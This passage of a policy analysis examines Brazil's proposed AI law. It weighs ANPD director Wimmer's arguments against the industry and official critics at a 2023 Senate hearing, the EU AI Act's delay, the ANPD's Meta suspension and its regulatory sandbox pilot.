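Ferreira also assumed that the leading powers do without such rights, but China and the United States both have some. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, from 2021, lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect them and refuse decisions made only by automated means. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has long required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Neither country had a general AI law like Europe's, so Ferreira's argument holds up much better for the bill's overall design than for the rights. Spíndola's examples have since diverged: Japan chose a light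 law without fines for companies, while South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI.

Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025), two of whom served with Wimmer on the commission, answer the charge more directly. They argue that Brazil took its own, less prescriptive path by relying on existing sector regulators, coordinated by the ANPD, while Europe centralised supervision in a new AI Office. Wimmer proposed the same arrangement for Brazil in 2023. The contrast is somewhat overdrawn, since national authorities still supervise most AI systems in Europe, and banks answer to their usual financial supervisors. It also concerns only who enforces the rules, and the Senate's text has moved closer to Europe's on the rules themselves.

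### What Europe's delay changes

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union said it did this mainly because the technical standards that companies need and the national authorities were both late. It also conceded that compliance had been a heavier burden than expected.

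If a supplier puts a system on the market before the new dates, the Act's high-risk rules will cover it only after a significant change in its design. Until then, the supplier can go on selling new copies of the same model without meeting those rules. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

The delay also affects the right to explanation in Article 86. The amendment doesn't mention that article, and *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that obligations the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates. So the right has formally applied since August 2026. But the article that defines high-risk systems doesn't apply until December 2027, and a company could also invoke the exemption for older systems. Until a court decides otherwise, someone refused a loan in Europe would be wise to rely on the GDPR.

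Europe has largely kept its model. The original bans have applied since February 2025, and the amendment added two more. It also lightened some duties, such as documentation for smaller companies and staff training in AI, but left the high-risk category and Article 86 in place.

Criticism of the European regulation nonetheless carries over to the Brazilian bill it inspired, as Aith (2025) observed in *Regulação da IA para proteção de direitos fundamentais*. Because the AI Act's high-risk duties were delayed, no company has yet had to comply with them. Supporters of the bill can still cite the Act as a design, but not as proof that these duties work, and critics can't point to measured damage from them.

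The EU's delay of its high-risk duties makes Wimmer's choice of precedent look better than it did in 2023. Her argument never depended on the AI Act's success. The rights to explanation and review already have a track record under the GDPR and the LGPD, while the high-risk duties have no comparable record anywhere in the EU. Wimmer also told the senators that the ANPD would need strengthening before it took on more powers. The EU delayed because its standards and authorities weren't ready after two years, so Brazil should expect to need at least as long.

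## How does she answer the charge that the bill is premature and too burdensome?

Wimmer has a good answer to the claim that regulation and innovation are incompatible, and a reasonable one to the fear that regulators will contradict each other. She has said much less about what the bill would cost a small company, which was the most practical complaint at the Senate hearing of 24 October 2023. Senators later made the changes that most reduced the bill's burden.

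### The critics' case

Loren Spíndola, speaking for the software companies' association ABES, told senators that Brazil had no legal vacuum on AI, according to the Senado Federal transcript. Anyone harmed by a system could already go to court under the consumer, civil or criminal code or the LGPD, she said, and Congress could deal with any remaining problems one at a time. She welcomed the idea of governance rules but found the bill's rules far too prescriptive. She said a start-up should be able to give the work to existing staff, because a dedicated AI ethics officer costs money. She also said there would be no ChatGPT if the bill had been in force, and complained that the bill addressed only risks while Brazil had few AI research centres and lacked the computers for serious research.

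Two of the other critics were public officials. Ferreira, of the national mint, wanted Brazil to agree on an AI strategy first and then write a law to fit it. He worried more about Brazil falling behind in innovation than in regulation. He argued that detailed rules in a statute could be out of date within a year, before they took effect, and that only Congress could change them. He preferred a law that set out principles and left the details to each sector's regulator.

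Balbino, a senior official at the telecoms regulator Anatel, accepted that the debate was necessary but warned that the faster Congress legislated, the more likely it was to regret the result. He said some AI systems might one day need certification, as medicines do, but nobody yet knew which systems or which tests, and people were already arguing about who would certify them. Neither man had a product to sell, although Anatel has an obvious interest in which agency does the certification.

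Hélio Moraes of the Brazil-Canada Chamber of Commerce made a milder version of the argument. He supported regulation but told the senators to watch the dose, because earlier rules had held back internet telephony and pagers. Canada, he said, had invested in AI research for years before it turned to a law. (The Canadian bill he described lapsed in January 2025 without becoming law.)

Together, the critics' objections made a serious case against the bill. Its burdens would come early and fall most heavily on small firms, while its benefits would depend on an inexperienced regulator and on lawmakers' guesses about a changing technology.

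The claim about ChatGPT is the weakest part of the argument. OpenAI built the system in the United States and released it on 30 November 2022, the day before the jurists approved their draft. The 2023 bill doesn't forbid chatbots or put them on the high-risk list. Its duties for ordinary systems would have applied, so at worst Brazilians might have got ChatGPT later than other people. Spíndola was right, though, that nobody had written the text with ChatGPT in mind, and the senators later had to add rules for generative AI.

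### Does existing law already do the job?

When the chair opened the debate, Wimmer again compared AI regulation with the LGPD. She argued that an AI law could likewise set conditions on a technology without forbidding it, and promote competition and new business models along with individual rights.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that regulating AI means banning it. It doesn't address Spíndola's point about the legal vacuum, and it even helps her a little, because if the LGPD already strikes the right balance, Congress could leave AI to the LGPD. The better replies came from two cases the jurists had heard about in 2022. Brazil's pandemic aid payments showed that a right to sue is worth less when the courts are full, and the Hungarian emotion detector showed that data protection law can fail to cover a system's supplier.

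The ANPD tested the reach of existing law in July 2024. Meta had changed its privacy policy on 26 June to let it train generative AI on its users' information. On 2 July the ANPD's board suspended the new policy in Brazil, citing an imminent risk of serious and possibly irreparable harm to users' fundamental rights. It gave Meta five working days to prove compliance and set a fine of R$50,000 for each day it failed to comply. According to Congresso em Foco, Meta called the decision a setback for innovation and competitiveness in AI, and said it would delay the benefits of AI for Brazilians.

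Wimmer told journalists that she found the company's objection natural. She said the ANPD did not want to prevent innovation, but innovation could not come "at any cost" and had to respect people's fundamental rights. She added that the agency had to act when it saw violations of the LGPD.

The suspension lasted just under two months. Meta switched off some of its generative AI features in Brazil in July and then negotiated. The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August 2024 after accepting a compliance plan. The plan required Meta to notify users by email and in its apps, and to give them a simpler way to refuse. The agency kept the ban on using the data of people under 18 while it continued to examine the case.

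This outcome supports Wimmer's claim that a regulator can attach conditions to a technology without stopping it. Meta was also partly right, because Brazilians did have to wait. But the ANPD did this with existing law rather than an AI law, which is roughly what Spíndola had said was possible. The LGPD worked here because the dispute was about personal data. It would have given the agency much less legal basis to act if Meta had trained a dangerous system on data that identified nobody. The case is also weak evidence about the burden on small firms. Meta had the money for lawyers, a redesigned form and a two-month delay, but a start-up with one product might not survive the same order.

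### What the sandbox can and can't do

Wimmer responded to Spíndola's remark about ChatGPT by saying that a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies test new products under adapted rules, was the kind of tool that could reconcile innovation with protection. The ANPD had recently opened a public consultation on one. Spíndola congratulated her on the proposal a few minutes later, and ABES afterwards advertised the ANPD's call for participants.

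The ANPD then picked Wimmer by lot to examine the draft rules for its board, which gave her a large say in them. In *Voto nº 28/2024/DIR-MW/CD*, an opinion she signed on 2 January 2025, Wimmer (2024) recommended a 20-month pilot with up to three participants, who would mainly test ways of making AI decisions understandable to the people affected. Brazil's 2021 law on start-ups lets regulators suspend rules for companies in a sandbox, but the ANPD chose to keep the whole LGPD in force. Participants get guidance from the agency, and if they follow it and the sandbox rules in good faith, the agency won't open penalty proceedings over problems that arise in the tests.

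The same opinion is the best evidence of how she thinks about red tape. The agency's staff had copied a rule from the insurance and land transport regulators' sandboxes requiring companies to declare that their directors and controlling shareholders had no relevant convictions or bans. Wimmer deleted it because nobody had explained its purpose and it was out of proportion to the risks. She also merged two other declarations into one, dropped a certificate about court-supervised restructuring and extended the time for applications from 15 to 45 days.

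Her standard, that a requirement needs a purpose and should be proportionate to the risk, is a good one. The commission's own draft doesn't always meet that standard, since it requires a risk assessment even for a spam filter.

The sandbox is a weaker reply to the ChatGPT objection than it first seemed, because its rules exclude tests in the market or open to the public, and OpenAI tested ChatGPT by releasing it to the public. The Senate's version of the bill protects experiments more broadly because it exempts research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market. Companies still experimenting at that stage wouldn't need one of the pilot's three places.

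The pilot has also moved slowly. ANPD's October 2025 ranking, *Resultado final do Edital nº 2/20025*, lists six approved companies, with places for the top three: Metatext, Synapse and IA Greenworld. By the time testing began, Prevvine, which had come fourth, was taking part and IA Greenworld was not. The first of six test cycles started on 18 March 2026, nearly two and a half years after Wimmer cited the project to the senators.

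ANPD's *1º Relatório Parcial de Monitoramento*, published on 2 July 2026, covers that first cycle, which was preparatory and produced no test results.

| Company | Product | First cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Metatext | Security for AI agents and generative AI | Reduced the scope of its test to transparency and the anonymisation of bank customers' data |
| Synapse | Management of passenger flows on railways | Set up a secure connection to the University of São Paulo, which runs the technical tests |
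| Prevvine | Medical language model for Brazil | Connected its system to the university's evaluation software after three rounds of adjustments |

For the second cycle, the team planned to have five health professionals from different parts of Brazil each give Prevvine's system 30 prompts. Those 150 prompts would be enough to find some obvious faults, but not to establish that a medical product is safe. The lessons from the first cycle were mostly administrative, such as using a shared platform instead of email and writing a guide to synthetic data. The sandbox was due to end in December 2026, so the ANPD had about nine months for all six cycles.

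### Who pays for compliance?

None of this reduces the ongoing cost of the law for the thousands of companies outside the pilot. Even for participants, the call that ABES publicised offered free entry but no technical or financial resources from the ANPD. The university did set aside a computer for Synapse's tests, and the companies got answers to their emailed questions within two days.

The pilot gives a small hint of what compliance might involve. The companies had to fill in forms on their systems' design, data flows, security and use of outside services. These forms resemble parts of the documentation that the bill requires for high-risk systems. Prevvine needed a separate meeting with the university team to discuss some of its answers. Three firms in an unfamiliar pilot are poor evidence of the normal burden, but their experience makes Spíndola's worry more believable, because an ordinary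 start-up would have to produce such documents without a university team's help.

Wimmer could have given a better answer by citing her own agency's work. In January 2022, while she was on its board, the ANPD relaxed some LGPD duties for small companies, including start-ups. They don't have to appoint a data protection officer, they can keep simpler records and they get twice as long to meet many deadlines. An AI law could do the same. But companies lose these concessions if they handle data in a high-risk way, and using innovative technology counts towards that, so many AI start-ups would get no relief.

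The senators went further in meeting the complaints about cost. At the hearing, Ferreira gave the example of a tiny company that sells a biometric system to a large one. Under ordinary law, the tiny company would usually pay for damage only if it was at fault. The 2023 bill would have made it liable even without fault, because biometric identification was on the high-risk list. He made a similar point about medical AI. If a medicine has a known side effect and regulators approve it anyway, the maker isn't normally liable for that effect, but under the bill every wrong prediction could count as a defect. Wimmer didn't reply. The Senate's text largely removes the problem by leaving liability to the consumer and civil codes, so being on the high-risk list no longer automatically makes a company liable without fault.

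Other concessions are harder to defend as help for small business. An intermediate draft classed the systems that recommend content on social networks as high risk, but senators removed them from that category before the final vote. The change mainly benefited some of the largest companies in the world. Senators also limited explanation and review to high-risk systems, which cut costs for companies of all sizes but left people affected by other systems without those protections. Industry didn't win everything, since the Senate kept a duty to pay for copyrighted works used to train AI.

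Varying the paperwork with the size of the company, without changing people's rights, would have been a fairer way to reduce the burden, because a wrongly refused loan does the same damage whatever the lender's size.

### One regulator or many?

Wimmer had presented the ANPD's case for a central authority in her opening speech, before any of the critics spoke. She thought centralised and decentralised regulation were compatible, because sector regulators would keep their powers under her plan. Companies, public bodies and citizens would gain one clear source of guidance, with fewer overlaps and conflicting interpretations. The executive would keep control of policy, including the national AI strategy, and an advisory council would represent society.

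Ferreira spoke next and rejected this. According to the Senado Federal's record of his speech, he argued that coordination at this level was a job for government because it has democratic legitimacy. Wimmer also wanted elected governments to set policy, but she and Ferreira disagreed about who should have the final word on what the law means. In *PL 2338* (2024), its proposals to the Senate committee, the ANPD claimed a leading role, arguing that data protection runs through both the public and private sectors.

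The Senate largely adopted her model. Brasil de Fato (2024) described the result as a national system of state bodies, self-regulatory organisations and experts under the ANPD's supervision.

Meanwhile, sector regulators have moved ahead with AI regulation without a coordinator, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). In April 2025 Anatel adopted eight binding principles for AI in telecoms, similar to the kind of rule Balbino had recommended. The Federal Council of Medicine's rules, which took effect in August 2026, leave the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to the doctor and forbid AI systems to give patients a diagnosis directly. In July 2026 the securities regulator created a technology division that will write guidelines on the use of advanced computing tools.

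Ferreira can point out that regulators who know their sectors produced rules while the general bill was pending in the Chamber, but Wimmer can point to Prevvine, whose medical product has to satisfy both data protection law and the rules of its own sector. The ANPD noted possible overlaps and said the rules might need harmonising. So far this suggests possible confusion, but neither source describes a company that received contradictory orders.

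A central authority would most help companies that sell the same system to banks, hospitals and phone operators. For a firm that works in one sector, it could just add a second regulator. The ANPD can also reduce uncertainty only if it gives answers reasonably quickly, and it isn't yet clear that it will, because its rules on AI are unfinished.

### Is it too early?

Wimmer never answered Balbino's warning about haste. He gave it after her main replies, and she used her closing remarks to ask Congress to keep its technology bills consistent, which Balbino agreed with.

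Ferreira's demand for a strategy is now much weaker. Brazil already had an official AI strategy in 2023, which Wimmer mentioned in her opening speech, although Ferreira evidently wanted a more developed one. In July 2024 the government presented a national AI plan worth about R$23 billion over several years, covering computing power, research and training. The plan also partly addresses Spíndola's complaint about the lack of public investment.

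Balbino's argument about institutions is stronger. He said that a regulator needs autonomy, trained staff and a working culture, and that a rule may go unapplied for five or ten years while the responsible body learns its job. The ANPD's record gives him some support. But his account of Anatel also counts against waiting. Congress created the agency in the 1990s to deal with landlines and payphones, and he said it had learned a great deal and made many mistakes as mobile phones and broadband arrived. Anatel learned by regulating, so if a new supervisor needs years of practice, postponing the law would delay that too.

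Waiting also harms the public. When the Senate passed the bill, Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, told Brasil de Fato that the bill was urgent because AI was already in use in Brazil. She considered the text a minimum that the Chamber should add to.

Ferreira's argument that detailed rules would become outdated is stronger now than it was in 2023, because the Senate's text is already two years old. The bill partly addresses this by letting the supervisor add new high-risk uses by regulation, without a new law. Wimmer told the senators that experience from the sandbox should inform such regulations. The supervisor couldn't use this power to change the definition of AI or the list of people's rights, so Congress needs to get those right before it votes.
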